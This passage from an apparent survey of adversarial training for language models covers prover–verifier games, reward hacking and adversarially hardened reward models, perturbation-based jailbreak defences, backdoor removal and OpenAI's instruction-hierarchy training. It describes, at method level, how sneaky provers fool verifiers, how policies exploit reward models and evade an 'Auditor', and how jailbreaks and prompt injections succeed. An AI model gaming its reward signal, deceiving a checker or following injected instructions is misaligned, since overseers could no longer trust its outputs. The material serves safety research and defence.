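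The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each prompt gives the prover one of two roles, chosen at random. In both roles, the prover should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same kind of loss as a reward model.

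To compute the prover's reward, take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score of the solutions written for the same problem in the same role. Call the result $V'$. Then

$$R=\begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky. The last line penalises any unconvincing solution, even one that fits. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the more obvious rule of a fixed penalty for every solution that doesn't fit the role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics.

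Each round starts by training a fresh verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are correct. A new prover then trains against that verifier. Keeping the old provers' solutions guards against the kind of cycling seen in the two-tactic game.

The verifiers became harder to fool with each round of training. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers, which needed more training steps to find an exploit after each round. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack after the first round, though the attacks were limited to 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth round. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily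 predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Human contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. Its final solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct more often, though less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

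The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this to its sharing weights with the sneaky prover, a problem also seen in attacker–defender self-play.

The game needs problems with known answers to determine which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on one set of easy mathematics problems and don't report using it for a released model. Later work on reward models tries to do without known answers.

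### Why the reward model is a target

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and then scores answers unlike any it has seen, so it overrates some of them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including the overrated ones, so these mistakes matter more than they would if they fell on answers at random. Training too hard on the score produces answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

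Suppose a model writes sixteen answers of equal quality, and the reward model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average, even though it is no better than the others. With a thousand answers, the average overrating rises to about 3.2 points.

Real errors are probably worse, because they cluster in answers unlike those the reward model learned from. As training moves the language model away from its starting point, it gives more of these answers. The KL penalty only slows this drift.

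Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe the model being trained as an adaptive attacker on its own reward model. This attack has the same form as a jailbreak, but its success is easier to define, which helps the defence. A reward model has plainly failed if it scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, whereas it is hard to define every harmful answer.

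### Training reward models on answers they overrate

Adv-RM, from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, trains a model to find such answers. The difficulty is to recognise them without asking people. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as a rough check. The attacker's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

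Here $r_1$ is the reward model under attack, $r_2$ is a second reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to an ordinary model's answers. $C$ is large enough that the second line always gives a lower reward than the first. The attacker therefore has to score well on $r_1$ first, and its reward then rises as the score from $r_2$ falls. When $\lambda$ is above 1, lowering the $r_2$ score increases the reward more than raising an already high $r_1$ score by the same amount.

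For ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with quality, so penalising disagreement throughout RLHF would mostly add noise. Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and a judge preferred an alternative:

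| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

The human figures are based on 50 examples per method, but the attack clearly works. Simply running RLHF for too long and collecting the results fooled the same reward models 18% to 24% of the time, according to the human judges. Llama's 24% is the odd figure. Language-model judges may wrongly accept the same answers as the reward model, in which case they would understate the attack's success.

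Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated answer with a better-than-average ordinary one and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Adding many more pairs made the final chat model worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks, a problem the prompt attackers also had.

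When the reward models repaired with Adv-RM were used for RLHF, the chat model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test, where a stronger reward model stood in for human judgement, the chat model's peak quality rose only slightly. Adv-RM would therefore add little if developers could stop RLHF at exactly the right moment, but they don't know in advance when that is. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

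The method can miss answers that both reward models overrate, because the attacker isn't rewarded for finding them. Bukharin and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's own released reward models, but they repaired only research models with 8 billion parameters. They don't report using the method for a production model.

Tamber and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, attack reward models with small edits to existing answers instead of newly written ones. They change letters, swap words or insert an unrelated sentence, and train the reward model not to give the altered answer $y'$ a higher score than the original $y$. The added penalty is proportional to

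$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero as long as the edit doesn't raise the score. Training on one kind of edit often failed to protect against others. Combining several kinds gave stronger protection, sometimes better than training only on the attack used in the test, and chat models trained with the combined reward models showed less reward hacking. This is academic work, with code and models published for others to study.

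Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and detect attempts to exploit it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" model to exploit a frozen reward model while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During RLHF, the Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't rewarded for flattery, and an Auditor trained in one field helped suppress exploits in others. If these results hold more widely, a developer wouldn't need a separate Auditor for every kind of exploit. The study proposes a method and doesn't describe how a released model was trained.

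### When the model and its reward model fail together

Hardening the reward model alone leaves the chat model's existing faults in place. Training only the chat model has a worse problem, because a reward model that likes a harmful answer will go on teaching it. ARES, a system from Stony Brook University and Amazon's responsible AI team for its Nova models, tests both at once. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, have a third model write each attack prompt along with a harmful answer and a safe one. A judge model rates the chat model's own answer, and the reward model scores all of them. Liang and colleagues sort the failures by what needs repair:

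- If the reward model favours the prepared harmful answer but the chat model behaves safely, only the reward model needs repair.
- If the chat model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it low, the reward model is working, and ordinary reinforcement learning can correct the chat model.
- If the chat model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it high, nothing in the training would correct the mistake, and both need repair.

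The attack writer builds prompts from a list of topics, personas, goals and tactics. When an attack succeeds, the weights of the items used in it rise by up to 40%. Related items also gain weight, and each weight is capped, to keep the search from narrowing to a few items that have already worked. A model trained on these attacks gave safe answers on HarmBench 95% of the time, compared with 88% for a model trained on attacks drawn evenly from the list.

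The order of repair matters. ARES first retrains the reward model on the cases that fooled it, mixed with general data on helpfulness and over-refusal, and only then uses it to train the chat model. Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. For comparison, they put the same starting model through the same two repairs with 10,800 examples from a public safety collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, in place of the 4,000 that ARES generated:

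| Test | Starting model | Public safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

General knowledge and mathematics scores stayed close to those of the original Qwen model. Leaving the examples of wrongly refused requests out of the mixture raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 19%.

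The clearest evidence of how much repairing the reward model adds comes from HarmBench. Training the chat model alone, with 3,000 attack prompts and the original reward model, reached 86% safe answers. The full method, which also repairs the reward model, reached 91% with 2,000 prompts. The two runs differ in other details, but a better result from less data suggests that the original reward model had been limiting the training.

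In a second round of attacks, the share that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This drop may overstate the improvement, because the same attack generator had supplied the training data. ARES covers only single requests in readable text. It isn't designed for strings found by gradient search, and Liang and colleagues leave agents that use tools to future work. Despite the Amazon connection, they report results only for open models and don't mention using ARES for Amazon's Nova models.

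### Learning to pass for the reference answers

A reward model can also learn without anyone ranking answers. It can learn to distinguish reference answers from the language model's answers, while the language model learns to make its answers indistinguishable from the reference answers. Generative adversarial networks use the same idea, with photographs in place of reference answers and an image generator in place of the language model.

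A discriminator can't train a language model as directly as it trains an image generator, because text consists of discrete tokens. The methods below address this problem in different ways.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which trains a model against its own previous version, without a separate discriminator. The old version generates answers meant to pass for human, using prompts that already have human answers, and the new version learns to distinguish the two. The new version's score for an answer depends on how much more probability it assigns to that answer than the old version does, so training it to score human answers higher also makes it more likely to write like them. In practice this is the DPO loss, with the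 human answer as preferred, the old version's answer as rejected, and the old version as the reference model. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on a set of reference answers, and reused 50,000 prompts from that set. SPIN raised the model's average on a public collection of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought no such gain, and SPIN did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs. The reference answers also limit how much the model can improve, because once its answers have the same distribution as the human ones, no opponent could tell them apart and there is nothing more to learn.

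Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), from Microsoft Research, keeps the discriminator and makes its score a reward. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat as the teacher and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as the students. The game is

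$$\max_{G}\,\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(G(x))\big)\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the teacher's answer, $G(x)$ is the student's and $D$ is the discriminator's score. The discriminator's loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the teacher's answer always preferred. The student learns through GRPO, which needs only scores. The difference from RLHF is that the discriminator keeps learning as the student changes.

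When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. Tricks such as padding soon stop working in that case, because the discriminator learns to identify the student's answers by them.

On a test where 50 means parity with a reference answer from GPT-4o, the largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain imitation of the teacher's answers and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. That the student outscored its teacher suggests that the test can't distinguish between answers this close in quality. Human evaluation gave firmer evidence for GAD. In almost every comparison, evaluators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternatives less than 30% of the time.

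Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta later retrained GAD in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), using three other models as judges. Its gains over plain imitation varied with the student and the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the average gains were 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under the three judges. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, they were 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points under the same judges.

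Ma and colleagues also point to a weakness in what the discriminator learns. For a given prompt, its ideal score is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of giving answer $y$, $q$ is the probability of that answer among the student answers used to train the discriminator, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the student matches the teacher, every answer gets the same score and learning stops, as in SPIN. Until then, $q$ moves with every update to the student, and so does the reward.

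Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The ideal score of A exceeds that of B by $\log 16$, or about 2.8. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, and the discriminator trains on an equal mixture of the student's old and new answers, the difference falls to about 2.0. A still scores higher, but one unusual batch has less influence on the reward.

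Their version of the method therefore keeps the latest 4,096 comparisons and draws half of each discriminator batch from them. The student still learns only from its new answers. This version beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points. The 24 results share prompts and reference answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator fell below chance once at recognising new student answers, compared with six times under GAD. Similarly, the prover–verifier game reuses earlier provers' solutions and AdvGame averages recent parameters, which keeps a model from learning only about its latest opponent.

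SPIN and GAD use an adversarial setup, but they train on ordinary prompts, and their published gains are in answer quality, not resistance to attack. A student model may learn its teacher's refusals, but only for the kinds of request in its training data. The UCLA, Microsoft and Meta teams all tested their methods on open models, and none reports using them to train a production model.

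## Training against computed perturbations of inputs and activations

A trainer who has a model's weights can compute an attack without using another model to write it. The trainer uses gradients to find small changes to the input or activations that would make a harmful answer more likely. Of the adversarial training methods for language models, this is the closest to the min-max objective as researchers first used it on images. GPT-Red's method differs because GPT-Red has no access to the defender's weights.

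The trainer can change the tokens of the prompt, the vectors that represent those tokens, or the activations, which are the numbers the model's middle layers compute from those vectors.

### Changing the tokens

Tokens are the hardest to search over because they are discrete. GCG, the gradient-guided attack used in several of the tests above, took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow to repeat at every training step.

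In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) got round this by continuing earlier searches instead of starting a new one at each step. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 partly optimised attacks. Each step draws eight, improves them with five rounds of GCG, and then updates the model. One loss term pushes the model away from the harmful answer, another pulls it towards a fixed refusal, and a third is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

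GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, which rewrites prompts in ordinary language.

### Changing the vectors

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so the search used on images also works on them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) add a separate small change to each token's embedding and improve it over ten gradient steps. They call this continuous adversarial training (CAT). One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for each attack update in R2D2.

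On Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral 7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%. The perturbations seem to be what helps, because the same kind of fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points, or one of the 40 requests tested. Searching for perturbations with one gradient step instead of ten worked about as well against GCG.

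### One step of latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose middle layers because models represent more abstract features there. A single perturbation might then have the same effect as many differently worded prompts.

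Take the policy against revealing the endings of new films. The trainer needs a request $x$ for an ending, a safe answer $y_w$ that declines, and a harmful answer $y_l$ that gives the ending away. Write $P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ for the probability of answer $y$ when the program adds $\delta$ to the activations. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The program runs the request through the model and picks out its activations at a few layers, usually four. It will alter them only at the positions of the request's tokens, not the answer's.
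2. With the weights held fixed, it looks for the change that best brings out the harmful answer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

3. It then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce the opposite loss, plus a term for ordinary ability:

$$-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x,\delta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

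The last term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. Here $x'$ is a harmless request with no perturbation, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Sheshadri and colleagues used this penalty for Llama 3, but for Llama 2 they used ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

Like the attacks on images, step 2 searches by making repeated small moves within the limit $\epsilon$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a reimplementation that makes 16 such moves, with $\epsilon = 6.0$, at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

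The perturbation matters because a model that already behaves well learns little from the unperturbed request. Suppose the harmful answer is one word long and the model gives it 1% of the time. The loss term that penalises this answer is then only 0.01. If the perturbation raises the probability to 90%, the term rises to 2.3, and training has a larger error to correct. The program adds perturbations only during training, so users get a normal model.

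### How large the perturbation may be

If $\epsilon$ is too small, the perturbed request is nearly identical to the original, and the method reduces to ordinary refusal training. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the perturbation can erase what distinguishes the request from a harmless one. The model can then lower its loss only by refusing very broadly or by losing ability elsewhere.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a small Google model, with different perturbation limits and loss settings. Some were robust but useless, while others were slightly more capable than the original model but less robust. They write in the main text that larger limits make the model more robust and less useful, but they describe the reverse in the appendix. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a trade-off exists than evidence of how the limit $\epsilon$ controls it. Sheshadri and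 colleagues had to search for a workable limit in every experiment, and found that the choice of layers and data also affected the results.

Hu and colleagues dropped the limit on the perturbation's length and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. But no setting makes a model safe against every perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the length limit at test time, the embedding attack broke all their models, whether or not they had been adversarially trained.

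### What the methods cost

CAT and LAT both use about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, and a variant of CAT that uses a preference loss uses 299 times fewer. The saving in computer time is much smaller, since a GPU handles many passes in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues put it at about 36-fold in GPU-hours for LAT. The figure for CAT also assumes that R2D2 takes 2,000 updates, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500.

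*MixAT* (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) gives rough prices for training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model: $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $8 with LAT. Even R2D2 is cheap for a company at this model size.

The loss of usefulness is harder to measure because it depends so much on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, compared with plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B, LAT combined with embedding perturbations lowered GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 14.3% to 3.3%. A general knowledge score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written by GPT-4. But when Dékány and colleagues tested the released model on XSTest, the over-refusal test, it answered only 63.6% of the requests, while the original Llama answered 98.0%.

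CAT causes the same kind of damage. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang applied it to six open models and compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral 7B won 91.0% of these comparisons before CAT and 15.8% after. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%, but GCG still succeeded against it 20.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for Mistral.

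### Whether the robustness carries over to text

It isn't obvious why a model trained on altered numbers should also withstand altered words, as all this assumes. For their 7-billion-parameter models, Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Two vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so swapping one word for an unrelated one would take a change roughly 20 to 30 times the limit. The training therefore probably never covers any alternative wording of the prompt.

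Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason for the carry-over. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from $N$ examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last $M$ of them by up to $\rho$ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size $\epsilon$, the error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

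plus a constant, where the $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the embedding step stretches different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers this bound. But the attacker in the theorem also makes continuous changes, to numbers and not to words, so the proof leaves out the very jump that is in doubt.

Fu and Wang also tried penalising uneven stretching, as the bound suggests. This nearly doubled Vicuna's win rate but cut Llama 3.1's from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also gave the safety loss less weight in the same runs, so Vicuna's gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

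The experiments say more than the theory. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG, though the significance level they give corresponds to only four models. GCG is also the text attack most like the training, because it follows gradients too. Dékány and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks on Zephyr, including PAP, which rewords a request persuasively. They also counted how many of 40 requests fell to at least one attack:

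| Training | What it perturbs | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | Tokens | 0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, retrained | Embeddings | 12.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, retrained | Activations | 45.0% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| PAP rewordings only | Whole sentences | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
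| MixAT | Rewordings, then embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT clearly gives some robustness to attacks it never trains on, such as GCG strings and persuasive rewordings, but not enough to stop someone who tries several attacks. The LAT row probably understates how well that method works. Dékány and colleagues found LAT hard to tune, and on Llama 3 the released LAT model did far better than their reproduction (at least one attack succeeded in 40.0% of cases, against 67.5%).

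The reported figures also vary. PAIR's success rate against the same released R2D2 model is 7.5% here, while Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in their text and 60% in their results table.

MixAT is by far the most robust method in the table. It rewords a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded text, so the search starts from real text that already works as an attack. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. On Llama 3, preparing them all in advance raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25.0% to 52.5%. Dékány and colleagues say MixAT offers the best balance of robustness and usefulness, which I find hard to reconcile with their over-refusal results on larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, MixAT reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 7.5%,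 but the share of XSTest requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 47.2%.

These models partly learn the style of the training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely, and that politely worded harmful requests could also get past its refusals. The harmful training examples were nearly all blunt commands, and perturbing a blunt command doesn't turn it into a polite question.

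The best case for perturbing activations comes from removing backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase, planted during training, that makes a model behave harmfully. A trainer who doesn't know the phrase can't put it in a prompt, but can look for a change in the activations that has the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models with planted backdoors. On one of them, the average safety score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary DPO and +2.7 after DPO with LAT. They still needed examples of the kind of harmful text the trigger produced.

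### Later work

Most follow-ups try to widen what the perturbations cover. Hu and colleagues use a language model that takes a harmful answer and generates prompts likely to produce it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 most effective, and apply CAT to those. They report considerably more robustness than earlier methods. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the fixed harmful answer from LAT, so that training isn't tied to one way of failing, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on personality traits instead of harmful requests and reports similar robustness to LAT with a thousandth of the examples.

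In the one direct comparison on prompt injection, training against computed perturbations did worse than training on written attacks. *SecPO* (2026) describes six ways of adding embedding attacks to DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. With these methods, injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after DPO on a fixed set of written attacks. The comparison covers one model and one training objective, and DPO on written attacks had left little room for improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings on jailbreaks apply to injections.

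Human attackers are a harder test than any of these. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to jailbreak defended versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with LAT. Against the three open defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. More than 90% of the successful human attacks took several turns, while the training methods in this section mostly perturb single requests. A successful attack on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four defences tested.

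### Use in production models

None of these studies reports that a developer has trained a production model with R2D2, CAT or LAT. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic or Microsoft, but their affiliations don't show how either company trains its products, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe their public chat model as a research demonstration. The lack of reports is not evidence that developers have rejected the methods, because a developer has the weights the methods require and could add a perturbation step to its safety training without disclosing it.

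## What developers have published about their production models

The public description of GPT-Red is unusually long. Developers often devote only a paragraph or two to the adversarial training of their released models, in a product announcement or a system card, the safety document that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report training on attacks, but in very different amounts of detail. The most carefully controlled experiment any of the three has described used a research model that isn't available to users.

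### ChatGPT in early 2023

A few months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was training it on machine-written attacks, according to a March 2023 MIT Technology Review report quoted in Willison (2023). One chatbot played the adversary and wrote text meant to make another chatbot break its usual rules. OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them.

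This is the basic loop of automated red teaming followed by training on what it finds, and the quoted passage shows that OpenAI used it on a released product. The passage gives no success rates or other evidence of how well the method worked. It also leaves open whether the attacking chatbot learned from its results, and whether OpenAI paired the attacks with good answers or used them some other way.

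### The instruction hierarchy as a rule

In 2024 OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, as described in the first section. It originally had three levels, with system messages at the top, then user messages, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a level between the system and the user for companies that build products on its models.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned this ranking into a precise rule. Start with the set $F_0$ of all possible answers and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If $R_i$ is the set of answers that role $i$ would accept, the answers still allowed after role $i$ are

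$$F_i=\begin{cases}F_{i-1} & \text{if }R_i\text{ shares no answer with }F_{i-1},\\ R_i\cap F_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each role can only narrow the choices left by the roles above it. Suppose a bookshop tells its assistant to discuss only books. A customer can get answers in French, because an answer can be both about books and in French, but can't get a picnic plan, because no answer would satisfy both instructions. Taken literally, the formula would also reject the request for French if the customer asked for a picnic plan in French, because it accepts or rejects all of a role's instructions together. In their explanation, however, Guo and colleagues say that the model should drop only the conflicting instructions.

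Such a rule is appealing because one skill could protect against several kinds of attack. A jailbreak conflicts with a safety policy in the system message, and an indirect injection conflicts with the user's request.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model to follow the rule

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks that OpenAI has released publicly. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the answer. During training, an attacker model fills the slot. Guo and colleagues designed the tasks to avoid three problems.

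The instructions are very simple, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a certain PIN, because a model learns nothing about whom to obey when it fails only because a task is hard. They also have to stay simple under attack. Otherwise, an attacker could win by making the task harder, for example by turning a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words. This is difficult to prevent completely, as GPT-Red's requests for deeply nested data later showed.

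A model in training can learn to exploit a judge model, so Guo and colleagues graded answers with programs, which are harder to exploit. They could write and check each program in advance because the grade depends only on the high-ranking instruction, not on what the attacker writes. They had to leave out jailbreaks because no simple program can determine whether an answer is harmful.

The model can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees a password. One group of tasks therefore contains harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden. In one, the high-ranking message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, so an assistant that refuses to reveal it fails the task.

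The attacker is a frozen model without safety training. It reads the high-ranking instruction, drafts a message and sends it to a tool, which runs the current defender on the message and returns the grade. The attacker revises its draft until it stops or reaches its test limit. The defender then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning updates it based on the grades. Training also includes a small set of ordinary tasks to preserve the defender's other abilities.

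The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. This design falls between training on a fixed set of attacks and full self-play. Self-play later beat two attackers in the GPT-Red experiments, one of which was of this kind.

### What IH-Challenge changed

Guo and colleagues applied the training to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R:

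| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe answers, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Graduate-level science questions answered correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

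The second row is the most interesting because the training contained no judgements about harmful content. Guo and colleagues think the model got better at following a written safety policy because a harmful request is another low-ranking instruction that conflicts with a high-ranking one. If they are right, training on tasks that a program can grade can also have some benefit on tasks that can't be graded that way.

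The 100% in the third row is less impressive than it looks because a program generated those attacks in advance, so they couldn't adapt to GPT-5-Mini-R. The last row shows a real but modest downside. A separate score for how well answers match users' tastes also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 remote workers to attack the models and let them revise their attacks as often as they liked. Workers who succeeded against a given model on a given type of task split a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to attempt hard tasks and keep their methods secret. They broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks, making 33 attempts per task on average. Against GPT-5-Mini-R, they made 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7%. When a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

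A further experiment reversed the roles by freezing GPT-5-Mini-R and training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed, so the model still had weaknesses that a persistent attacker could learn to exploit.

The study also shows that a developer could make a worse model look better by publishing only its robustness figure. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's average score on tests of over-refusal, where higher is better, fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations also fell, from 77.3% to 61.3%.

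GPT-5-Mini-R was an experiment, but its training tasks reached production indirectly. Wallace and colleagues expanded IH-Challenge to train GPT-Red, whose attacks then helped train GPT-5.6. Guo and colleagues had asked what would happen if the attacker and defender both learned. They suspected that this would need rewards that a program can compute, because the two models might otherwise drift towards a goal other than robustness. GPT-Red's results fit that suspicion only loosely. GPT-5.6 did much better on direct injections, which programs usually grade, than on jailbreaks, which judge models grade. However, GPT-Red's lighter training on jailbreaks could explain the difference just as well.

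### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

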